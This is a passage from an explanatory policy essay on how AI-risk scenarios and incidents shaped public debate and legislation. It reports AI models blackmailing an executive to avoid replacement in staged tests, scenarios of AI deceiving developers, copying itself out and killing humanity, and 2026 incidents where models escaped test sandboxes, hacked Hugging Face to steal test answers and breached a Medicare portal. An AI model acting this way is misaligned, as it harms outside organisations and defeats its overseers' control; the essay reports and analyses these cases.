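The most detailed criticism came from people who take the danger seriously. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It compares research on AI "scheming" (secretly pursuing goals that people don't want) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers treated it as a breakthrough. Later Herbert Terrace recorded every sign another chimpanzee, Nim, made and found that trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

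Summerfield and colleagues give a similar example from AI. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described the model hiring a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretending to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who retold the story rarely mentioned that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

They object that a model may be capable of blackmail without having much tendency towards it, and that we learn little about that tendency from a scenario that leaves the model no other option. They add that the behavior often seems menacing because of the cover story. If a model was told to recommend one dessert, then learned that another was better and wavered between them, nobody would see a threat to humanity, though the conflict between instructions would be much the same. A model that blackmails convincingly in a test may be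 playing a role, like an actor who plays a gangster.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who later co-chaired the president's council on science and technology, made a harsher version of the argument. In Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times to get a headline, and that the AI was following instructions, not scheming. He added that a year later, nobody had seen the behaviour outside a test. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes his earlier accusation that the company was using fear to obtain regulation that would suit it.

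Sacks is right that the researchers tuned the test. Anthropic wrote that its researchers kept revising the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to behave harmfully, though the figure of 200 comes from Sacks. The charge that the models simply followed instructions is weaker, because Opus 4 still blackmailed Johnson in 37% of runs after the researchers had told it not to use personal affairs as leverage. Most models from other developers also used blackmail, although nobody had adjusted the scenario for them.

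The June study reports rates over 100 runs and includes a control condition, so the word "anecdote" doesn't fit it very well either. Its real problem is that the scenario is contrived, which the researchers admit. They say that putting the affair and the replacement so close together may have encouraged the models to use both, as a reader expects a gun in the first act of a play to go off later.

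The researchers also tested whether models behave badly only because they recognise a test. In 500 runs, they asked Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55% of the 107 runs where it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of the 324 runs where it stated that it was in a test. So contrived tests might understate the danger. But the researchers did not randomly assign the model's belief, and a model's written reasoning may not be what drives its behaviour.

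Their broader reply is that rare situations become common at scale. If one task in a million puts an agent under this kind of pressure, and companies run 50 million agent tasks a day, that is 50 cases daily. The argument is sound, but it needs estimates of how often the situation arises and how models behave in less extreme versions of it, and the blackmail test provides neither. The test does show that safety training had not ruled out blackmail, which is a fair reason to require testing before release, but it is little help in estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

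The dispute has returned with each new scenario. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes simulations in which Claude disobeyed a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive and helped an employee report a safety concern. The lead researcher accepted that the scenario was artificial but said it exposed serious gaps in control and accountability. Such tests are also becoming harder to run. In a discussion of *From 8B to Frontier*, a 2026 follow-up to the blackmail study, its researchers say that the latest Claude and GPT models are very good at telling a test from real use. A low blackmail rate in a new model may therefore mean only that the model recognised the test.

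### The drone experiment that nobody ran

Some reported tests of rogue AI turn out never to have taken place. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its human operator because the operator sometimes refused permission to strike. When its trainers penalised it for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to give orders.

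The Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, published a summary, and the story spread worldwide in early June. The Air Force denied it had run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a "thought experiment", though he maintained the outcome was plausible.

The story was an excellent three-sentence illustration of how a system can pursue the score it receives instead of what its designers want. It would have worked nearly as well if Hamilton had presented it as hypothetical. Because he presented it as a result, and it was discredited within days, sceptics could cite it whenever another AI horror story appeared. Anthropic's study is easier to defend because its researchers published their code, so anyone who doubts the result can run the test again.

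### How AI 2027 was built

A staged test shows how a model behaves over a few minutes, but not how such behaviour might add up to a disaster. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a year-by-year forecast in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, that stopped at 2026. In April 2025 he and four colleagues published a longer one, *AI 2027*, through the nonprofit AI Futures Project.

They wrote AI 2027 in chronological order, asking at each stage what would most plausibly happen next, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Separate papers forecast computing power, security and the pace of AI research. The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses each generation of AI to speed up the development of the next. By early 2027 its agents write software better than any person. They make research on algorithms about four times as fast,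 and a later model makes it about 50 times as fast. China steals one of the models, which gives American officials a reason not to slow down. Researchers then find signs that the newest model is deceiving them.

At that point the story splits into two endings. In one, the company pauses, returns to a more transparent design and keeps control. In the other, it keeps racing, and the AI systems kill all humans by mid-2030 to make room for more solar panels and data centres, as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* summarises it.

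Vice President JD Vance told *The New York Times* that May that he had read *AI 2027* and worried about such risks. But he doubted that the United States could safely pause if China didn't pause too. In *AI 2027*, the race with China is the reason things go wrong. The scenario got Vance's attention, but he apparently saw the same race as a reason not to stop.

### What critics attacked

Critics of AI 2027 first attacked its dates. Others, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, objected that the events in its long, uncertain chain were unlikely to all happen. That is a fair reply to anyone making the conjunction error, but it doesn't show that the ending is unlikely.

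The criticism of the growth assumptions was more serious. Part of the forecast relied on the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Suppose a model can do one-hour tasks and this length doubles every six months. Reaching tasks that take a working year, about 2,000 hours, requires 11 doublings, or five and a half years. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the 11 doublings take about 41 months. All the later doublings, however many there are, fit into the next 19 months, because 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 and so on adds up to 60 months.

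A physicist who writes under the name titotal pointed out that such a curve reaches infinity at a fixed date almost regardless of how capable models are today. In the example, a curve that starts at one-minute tasks also reaches infinity in month 60. The forecasters replied that there were reasons to expect acceleration, since someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one. They accepted some of the technical criticisms and later built a new model.

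Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disputed a different assumption in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that institutions adopt even powerful technologies slowly, so the world would change more slowly than AI advances in the laboratory. If they are right, the *AI 2027* scenario would be implausible even if every date in it were a few years later.

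### Revising a forecast in public

Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely single year for the key events in *AI 2027*, but thought it slightly more likely than not that they would come later. At the end of 2025 the *AI 2027* team published a new forecasting model and pushed its forecasts further out. The Irish Examiner reported that the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and put superintelligence at 2034. Kokotajlo wrote that the team had expected the key events after 2027 even when *AI 2027* was published, and that its timelines were now "a bit longer still".

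Opponents had already seen a chance to attack the forecast. In November 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, suggested that *AI 2027* needed a new name, since its authors now expected 2030. The newspaper headline about a "delay" to the destruction of humanity made a revised probability estimate sound like a change to a scheduled event.

Three months later the forecasts moved back toward earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A later revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), estimates that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the speed in the original story.

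That is a good record for a forecast that many people dismissed as fiction, but it still means most of the dates are wrong. AI 2027 predicted superhuman coders in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 90% of the predicted speed, the same progress would take about 26 months, and at 70% about 33, which moves the milestone to between May and December 2027. The delay could be longer, because in the story each advance speeds up the next, so a slow start delays everything after it.

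Honest revision puts forecasters at a disadvantage here. A forecaster who gives no dates never has to announce a delay, and one who refuses to update looks more consistent than Kokotajlo's team did. Anyone who saw only the headline about the delay would also think the team had become steadily more relaxed, even though they had since shortened their timelines again.

### An extinction story without dates

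The middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in September 2025, tells the story of Sable, an AI that a fictional company trains with a new method. Sable hides its aims, copies itself out of the company's control, and gains money and human helpers. It releases a disease that makes people more dependent on AI, and eventually everyone dies.

Yudkowsky and Soares insist that this is not a prediction. They argue that the end of a process can be easier to foresee than its path. Anyone can tell that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water without knowing how each molecule will move. Likewise, a beginner who plays a chess champion can expect to lose without knowing which moves will decide the game.

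This keeps a missed date from discrediting the argument, but reviewers still criticized the story. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed with much of the book but thought the sudden leap in Sable's abilities made the story sound like science fiction. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that the book's argument relied on such a leap, whereas gradual progress would let people learn from weaker systems first. In *New Scientist*, Jacob Aron rejected the book's conclusion altogether.

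Alexander's and MacAskill's objections concern more than the scenario's details. If AI improves gradually, developers may catch and correct a system like Sable before it can win, so the sudden leap matters to the conclusion in a way that the disease doesn't. The chess analogy also assumes that the opponent is already far stronger and wants to beat you, which is most of what sceptics dispute.

### With a story or without one

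When advocates describe only the outcome, people soon ask how software could possibly kill everyone. That's a reasonable question, and "a smarter opponent would find a way" persuades few people who don't already believe such an opponent is coming. But once advocates describe a specific route, a critic needs to find only one weak step in it.

A weak step in a scenario matters most when nothing else could take its place. The argument of *AI 2027* would still hold without the Chinese theft or the solar panels, since other events could lead to the same ending, but it would fail if AI sped up AI research only a little. In a short debate, correcting a detail like the theft sounds the same as refuting the argument, and the audience may reasonably conclude that a story with one mistake has others.

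Advocates make this worse when they use a detail to persuade people and then call it inessential after it proves wrong. The year in the title of *AI 2027* gave politicians reason to expect the problem before the next presidential election. A danger that might arrive in 2034 instead could be just as great, but many legislators would leave it to their successors. The date was therefore part of the political argument, even if it wasn't essential to the technical one. Yudkowsky and Soares avoided this mistake, but they ended up with a story whose details they told readers not to believe.

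In a staged test, researchers who leave the model many harmless options may see no misconduct and have nothing to show a committee. If they remove those options until the model misbehaves, critics can say the researchers forced it. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 later gave advocates unstaged events to cite, though these involved a different kind of misconduct.

### When officials watch a film

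Some officials have acted on stories that nobody claimed were true. In June 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. A few days later he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could happen. According to Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016), Vessey replied a week later, "the problem is much worse than you think". In September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers.

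The film did not have to be accurate, because its effect came from prompting Reagan to ask a question, which Vessey could put to specialists who knew the military's computers and had worried about them for years. But when Dunn asked whether to be worried about Claude, the answer came from an employee of the company that had built the model and run the test.

A House committee also showed part of *WarGames* at a hearing in 1983, and a later committee report on computer crime called the film's portrayal of dialling into other people's computers realistic. But teenagers in Milwaukee had recently broken into real systems, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, so the film was not the only reason for the law Congress passed in 1984.

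The evidence that other films influenced policy is weaker. Reagan wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, had left him "greatly depressed". But he also wrote that the country needed to do all it could to maintain a deterrent, which was already his policy. The arms treaty that admirers credit to the film came four years later. In 2023 Bruce Reed, a senior White House aide, told the Associated Press that President Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI, and had found more to worry about. Biden signed his executive order on AI soon afterwards, but his staff had been working on it for months.

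## Real incidents and the 2026 push in Congress

In 2026, AI developers admitted that their models had broken into the computers of real companies and a government agency. The admissions made it much harder for opponents of AI safety laws to dismiss stories of AI systems breaking free as fiction, or as tests that researchers had rigged, as they could for years. Members of Congress cited the break-ins in letters, bills and a hearing, but by early December they had not passed a law on frontier AI.

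### A model too good at hacking

The White House began to change its position before the public had heard of any break-in. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld it from general release and gave it to selected organisations so they could fix their systems. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* describes how the model affected the Trump administration, which had revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day. About 15 months later, administration officials were considering a formal government role in vetting new models, and the Commerce Department had made testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

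The order that President Trump signed in June was fairly weak. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) explains that the order's voluntary review gives the government at most 30 days of classified testing. Trump rejected an earlier draft that allowed 90 days because he thought it would stifle innovation. David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, dropped his opposition once the period was shorter. One of the three agencies in charge of the tests had recently lost a third of its staff.

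The government also had stronger powers. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

Officials already understood the kind of danger Mythos posed, since foreign hackers have attacked American companies and agencies for decades. They didn't have to believe that an AI might act against its developer to take the danger seriously. That may explain how the same president could order testing in June and ridicule talk of an AI takeover in September.

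### The break-ins

The public learned of most of the year's incidents between mid-July and late September, though some had happened months earlier.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test | January | September |
| A swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki | Spring | Early September |
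| An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal | June 19, Australian time | Late September |
| OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face | July | July 16 (the break-in) and July 21 (OpenAI's role) |

The Hugging Face break-in was the first incident to become widely known. According to OpenAI (2026), several of its models, including an unreleased prototype, were taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. The test environment had no direct internet access, and the models could install software only through an intermediary server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then guessed that Hugging Face might have the test answers, broke into its systems and took the answers from a database.

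The models were cheating on a test, and OpenAI found no sign of a larger aim. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI deactivated the prototype. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers called the incident the first real case of loss of control. OpenAI had not directed its models to attack Hugging Face, but people could still stop them once they noticed, so it was at most a brief and partial case.

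OpenAI could have noticed the problem sooner. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, pointed out in a letter to the company that its agents had first crossed its internet boundary on May 26. Its security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, and the company let the tests continue each time.

On July 30, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The outside company that built the tests had mistakenly left them connected to the internet, though Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no access. Anthropic later found the January case, then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious.

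Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

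That finding weakens a common objection to staged tests such as the blackmail test, which is that a model may misbehave because it knows nobody will get hurt. Mythos 5 damaged real systems while stating that it was in a simulation, so a model's stated belief that it is being tested is poor evidence that it would behave better in real use.

Other developers had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an August 4 report by the UK AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

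In most of these cases, people had asked a model to hack something and had removed the safeguards that would normally stop it. Anthropic therefore considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It also stresses that each of its incidents involved a single copy of Claude, which never tried to hide its actions or pursued a goal beyond its assigned task. Sceptics can reasonably argue that a model attacking the wrong target during a hacking test is very different from an AI takeover. The Australian case is harder to explain this way, because nobody had asked that agent to hack anything.

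### Australia's response

According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get private data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data, some of it non-public. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

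OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12 but did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until September 10. It emailed the news to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). On November 10, Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the regulator would enforce standards on every frontier AI company operating in Australia, including a duty to notify the government of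 incidents quickly. The government had not yet set the penalties.

The stolen data was minor enough that it has since become public. Albanese complained largely about a foreign company's three-month silence, which people can resent without any opinion on whether AI might escape control. He had more power to act than American legislators, since his party controls the lower house and his government writes most of the bills. Even so, by December Australia had only a plan, and legislation was due in 2027.

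### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. In a post on X, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. The post had more than 150 million views within two days.

Many insiders had said this before Coxon. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable departures or mass statements over safety at leading AI companies since 2023. The most recent had come in July, after the Hugging Face break-in, when more than 1,100 employees signed an open letter asking the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

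Coxon's warning differed mainly in who confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who still led alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The writer Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found such replies more shocking than the resignation. Coxon was also harder to accuse of talking up a company's value. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before receiving any shares.

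The quoted warning named an outcome and a decade, without the step-by-step story found in *AI 2027* or the tale of Sable. Its persuasive force came from who was speaking, and readers who wanted a concrete example could find several in that summer's news. A reporter for Fortune (2026) complained that such posts leave people anxious and unsure what to do next, a weakness that the experiments on fear would predict.

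### Old bills with new examples

*Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that calls for regulation had resumed on July 22, the day after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in. A day later, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) reported that the administration was watching the case, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act, which named the break-in as an example. However, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft dates from July 13, before either company had made the intrusion public. The idea for the bill therefore can't have come from the break-in, though the news made it a good week to introduce it.

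Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their bill even earlier, in September 2025, almost a year before they wrote that the hacks had "removed lingering doubts". In their letter, they blamed "rogue AI agent swarms", a phrase that fits the German wiki incident much better than Anthropic's incidents. Nolan (2026) had reported on September 7 that OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters revealed it.

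The proposal with the most powerful backers came from John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported on September 14 that the negotiators were discussing a duty of care. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. The senators were also debating whether to let the government block an unsafe model, a decision the developer could challenge in court, and whether to stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws.

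The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) gives Coxon's resignation too much credit for bringing three senators from opposite ends of the debate onto the same legislation. Roll Call reported that Thune and Klobuchar had already got a similar bill through committee in the previous Congress.

Other members proposed different remedies. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wanted large developers to publish safety frameworks, but their bill would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which turned some Democrats and safety advocates against it. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a kill switch that companies would control, whereas Lieu and Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Everett and Gold reported that Kennedy planned to ask the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous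 consent, which a single objection can block. Kennedy thought any larger AI bill "would be impossible" before the election.

The September 30 hearing exposed the same disagreement. Hawley, who chaired it, wanted to make AI companies liable for reckless design, while Democrats on the panel favoured mandatory standards and reviews. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* and the heads of METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, warned that hacking laws may not cover an AI agent's actions because prosecutors often have to prove intent, a standard written for people.

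The real incidents had shown that an AI agent could break into a stranger's computers, but Hawley still needed hypothetical attacks on worse targets to argue for a new law. He spoke of agents that crash a hospital emergency room or shut down a bank, neither of which had happened.

### The hoax claim, China and the pledge

On September 14 Trump wrote that AI "taking over the World" was a hoax, and compared it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. In the same post, which Solender quotes, he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. That is a fair question about chief executives, who may favour rules that hurt smaller rivals more, but it is a weaker objection to someone who had just resigned and given up shares.

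Trump added that the government already had tremendous power over AI companies. The Commerce Department's action in June gives that claim some support. But the power it used covers foreigners' access to a model and does little to stop a model from breaking out during a test inside its developer's offices.

House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its edge over China, though none of the main bipartisan bills would have imposed one. His worry about China was widespread among Republicans. At Hawley's hearing, Senator Rick Scott repeatedly warned about the Chinese Communist Party, and Senator Joni Ernst said the country must not fall behind China. The break-ins couldn't settle the dispute over China because they showed that American models were dangerous, but not that China would slow down if America did.

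Some Republicans rejected the word "hoax" but still opposed new rules for now. Thom Tillis wanted an effort like the Manhattan Project, but thought companies should first work out how to regulate themselves. The White House offered something similar on September 29, the day before the hearing. Trump and Johnson met AI executives, who signed a commitment to safety controls and audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but it could not be enforced in court. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat at the hearing, replied that Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments.

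Supporters never had close to enough votes. Even with all 47 Democratic votes, a bill needed 13 Republicans to reach 60 in the Senate, and 20 to override a veto there. Hawley could not win over most of the Republicans on his own subcommittee. On September 15, a week after Coxon's post, several Republican senators said they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch. The House then left for six weeks without a vote.

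### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) shows that the party's interest has outlasted the campaign. Hashim and colleagues counted three frontier AI bills, which also suggests that ambitions have grown.

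With the change of majority, Democratic leaders will choose the House committee chairs and decide what reaches the floor, so Johnson will no longer be able to keep AI bills off the schedule. But most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can still veto them. The pending bills will lapse in January, and their sponsors will have to start again.

### Incidents, insiders or the election?

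The timing of the surge in Congress suggests that the insiders' warnings did more to cause it than the break-ins did. A bill, letters and a White House statement came in late July, but Gold did not report momentum for a bipartisan Senate bill until September 10, seven weeks after OpenAI's admission and two days after Coxon's post. Solender and Rozen both linked the new activity to the warnings.

Some of the apparent effect of Coxon's resignation may be a delayed response to the summer's break-ins. Congress is normally away in August and returns after Labor Day, which fell on September 7, the day before Coxon resigned.

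Earlier warnings offer a better test, because well-known researchers had been leaving AI companies over safety since 2023 without such a reaction in Congress. The break-ins were new in 2026, and conservatives in Engagious' August focus groups found them more persuasive than executives' warnings. The most likely explanation is that the break-ins made Coxon's claim believable, while Coxon gave people a reason to care about break-ins that had done little visible damage. This explanation rests on one case, though, and the replies from current employees or the fall in AI-related shares on September 14 may also have mattered.

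The election is a poor explanation for the start of the surge, because everyone had known its date for years and activity in Congress jumped within a week. Few voters ranked AI among their top issues, and *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis by the newsletter Transformer, found little sign that the issue decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. If members had acted mainly for the campaign, they should have lost interest after it ended, but a month later they had not.

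The election probably affected how members responded to the attention. A candidate can get credit for a letter, a bill or a hearing in a few days, but passing a law means compromising with the other party just before asking people to vote against that party. The campaign also took legislators out of Washington for six weeks when the issue was most prominent.

### Why attention did not become law

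The political scientist John Kingdon gave an influential account of such moments in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three largely separate streams: the problems people notice; the remedies specialists develop, often long before anyone wants them; and politics, including elections, public mood and who holds office. Major change becomes likely when all three come together, which Kingdon called an open policy window. Advocates with a remedy ready wait for a problem to attach it to.

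The events of September 2026 closely fit the first two streams. Congress could respond within days because Lieu and Moran had a draft dated before the break-in became public, Hawley and Blumenthal had a year-old bill, and Thune and Klobuchar had one from the previous Congress. The political stream did not join them, because the president and the speaker opposed new rules and neither party had agreed on a plan.

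Kingdon also thought that windows close quickly, sometimes because the public moves on and sometimes because people feel they have dealt with the problem, even if they have done little. The White House pledge gave Republicans a way to say that companies were already acting. It did not persuade Hawley or the Democrats, but the missing votes were those of other Republicans.

The economist Anthony Downs explained why public attention to a problem fades in a 1972 essay on environmental politics, *Up and Down with Ecology*. In the cycle he described, a dramatic event alarms the public, which at first is confident that society can solve the problem. People then realize what a solution would cost and how many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. They become discouraged or bored, and their attention shifts to another issue. Agencies and programs created during the alarm usually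 remain after attention fades.

Expectations of a Senate bill within a week gave way to a standstill 19 days later, which looks like a very fast version of the cycle Downs described. But polls in late September and October still found most Americans worried about AI. The talks stalled among leaders who had never shared that worry, not because the public had lost interest. New disclosures kept arriving, from Hugging Face in July to Medicare in September, whereas Downs described interest fading after a single discovery. As of December, it is too early to tell whether the public will follow his pattern.

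Crises do sometimes lead to laws. Solender points to the Congress of 2021 and 2022, which passed large bipartisan bills on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. The gun law is the closest comparison because a specific event prompted it. President Biden signed it in June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Biden wanted to sign the law, and the deaths made delay hard to defend. The AI break-ins of 2026 caused no known deaths, and the president was hostile to legislation.

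The harm matters because it makes inaction riskier for a politician. A senator who blocked the bill after Uvalde had to answer to grieving parents, while one who let an AI bill wait in September 2026 had to answer to Hugging Face, a company that had contained the attack itself. Kingdon's theory suggests that the new Congress is a better time to act, since a change of majority is one of the most reliable ways for a policy window to open. If an AI agent shut down a hospital in 2027, legislators would have several drafts ready and leaders would be more willing to hold a vote, but a bill would still need the same president's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

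## How the example shapes the remedy and the wording of the law

Members of Congress who cited the same break-ins in 2026 proposed quite different laws. An example scenario describes a danger and also suggests a remedy, because listeners look for the point at which someone could have stepped in. Drafters then have to turn the example into a definition, which determines which later events the law covers.

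### From the example to the remedy

A story about an escaped AI agent makes people ask why nobody switched it off, and the AI Kill Switch Act directly addresses that question. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Rozen's *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend.

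A story about a novice who uses a chatbot and mail-order DNA to make a pathogen draws attention to the chatbot's answers and the supplier's decision to fill the order. The remedies it brings to mind are therefore testing models and screening DNA orders, rather than switching off a runaway machine.

The remedy that a story suggests may not address what actually went wrong. OpenAI was able to deactivate the prototype that broke into Hugging Face, but it had let the tests continue after two warnings from its own security systems. A kill switch works only if someone decides to use it, so a duty to monitor agents and report incidents would have addressed that failure more directly. The Medicare breach also supports such a duty, because OpenAI's security team knew about it for a month without telling Australia. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican behind the Kill Switch Act, also sponsored the *AI Incident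 Reporting Act*, which would require certain developers to send reports to the commerce secretary. Liability for harm to outsiders, as in the draft SAFE AI Act, might give a company a reason to investigate the first warning, though the damages for a break-in as minor as Hugging Face's would be small.

Politicians can also respond to the same incidents with opposite remedies. On September 3, 2026, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes break-ins by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models and claims that the ban "addresses these recent events". That month, the White House settled for the voluntary pledge that AI executives signed. The incidents drew attention to AI agents, but politicians probably chose between a ban and a pledge based on their existing views on regulation.

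### What state laws count as a catastrophe

California and New York have gone further than Congress. In August 2024, California's legislature passed state Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December and a rewritten version in March 2026. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the final version defines catastrophic risk exactly as SB 53 does.

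| | SB 1047: "critical harm" | RAISE Act as first passed: "critical harm" | SB 53 and final RAISE Act: "catastrophic risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Creation or use | Creation or use | Expert-level help in creation or release |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | Only as a crime (next row) | Any, if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
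| Other crimes by a model acting largely alone | Any that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Any that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Murder, assault, extortion and theft |
| Evading its developer's or user's control | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| People harmed | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least 100 dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
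| Damage | At least $500 million, except for weapons | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Other harms of similar gravity | Included | Not included | Not included |

Under SB 53, the deaths, injuries or damage must also come from a single incident. Summaries tend to leave out such details. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives California's threshold as 50 or more deaths, but the law also counts serious injuries, so an attack that killed nobody could qualify.

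### Where the listed harms came from

Most of the list goes back to President Biden's executive order of October 2023. It defined the models of greatest concern by three dangers: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. It required reporting on models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Wiener introduced SB 1047 just over three months later with the same computing threshold and the first two dangers, and SB 53 added the third. Two states now have all three dangers in their laws, although the order is no longer in force.

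The bioweapon demonstrations may have helped keep weapons at the top of the list, but they can't explain the wording, since officials had grouped these four kinds of weapon together for decades.

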